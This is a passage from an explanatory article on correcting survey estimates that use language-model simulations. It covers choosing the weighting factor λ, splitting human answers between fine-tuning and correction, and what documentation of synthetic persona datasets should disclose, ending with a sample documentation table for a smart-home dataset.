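In the example above, λ is 1. If λ is 0, the simulation has no effect and the estimate is the survey's 66%. If λ is 0.2, the estimate is (0.2 × 88) + (66 − 0.2 × 87), or 66.2%. A standard rule gives the λ that should make the estimate most precise.

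The four simulation methods the team compared had average errors of 35% to 86% without correction. Correction with 100 human answers and a well-chosen λ reduced the average errors to between 3% and 5%.

The chosen λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question, so the simulations had little influence on the result. They added about as much precision as surveying 1 to 14 more people. The models were small ones from 2024, and more accurate predictions would add more precision. But a simulator so stereotyped that the mother cooked in every home would add none, because the simulated parts of the formula would cancel out and leave only the survey's average.

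Correcting the overall figure can also make the figure for one group less accurate. In the diet survey, the average error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Research on housework is usually about the difference between men and women, so it would be safer to survey enough of each to correct their figures separately.

The correction leaves the 10,000 simulated homes unchanged, with mothers cooking in 88% of them, so it is no use to someone training a robot on those homes. Krsteski and colleagues suggest that people who need the generated answers themselves should use their human data for fine-tuning, while people who need only an accurate estimate should use most of it for the correction. When the team divided 1,000 human answers between the two, the error was smallest with 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction.

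### What the documentation should disclose

A later user can't judge a dataset's roles without knowing what its maker was aiming for. The documentation for the Korean personas names the national statistics service as a source, but not which tables the maker used, their date, or whom they covered. Song and Hong found that the largest difference in any subgroup's share was 1.81 points when they compared the personas with the population register for April 2026, but only 0.56 points when they used the 2024 census of Korean nationals. They want providers to disclose the source, date and population behind their figures, and to explain how they filled in combinations of characteristics.

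Documenting a dataset's shortcuts also helps users know what to check. Bae knew to check occupations because the documentation said that the dataset treated the influences on them as independent.

Greco and colleagues recommend keeping the probabilities, prompts, model versions, settings and rejected examples. Someone who runs the program again may still get different scenes, because companies change the models they host, but these records make it possible to find out why.

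For the company's dataset, repaired by adding evenings, the documentation might include these entries (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and target | Smart-home tests. Mothers cook in 65% of evenings, to match real families. |
| Reference | Name and year of the survey, the families it covers, and what it counts as cooking |
| Set by the program | Family members, ages, jobs and arrival times in every evening, and the cook in the 142 added ones |
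| Left to the model | The cook in the original 400 evenings, and all other tasks and dialogue in every evening |
| Drawn independently | The parents' jobs and the children's ages |
| Generation | Model version, dates, full prompts and temperature |
| Rejected scenes | 31 of the added evenings, 24 of them because the mother cooked instead |
| Repairs | Mothers cooked in 88% of evenings before the addition. A column marks the added evenings. |
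| Final role shares | Counts for every task, including those that the company didn't try to correct |
| Families left out | Single parents, same-sex couples and homes with grandparents |
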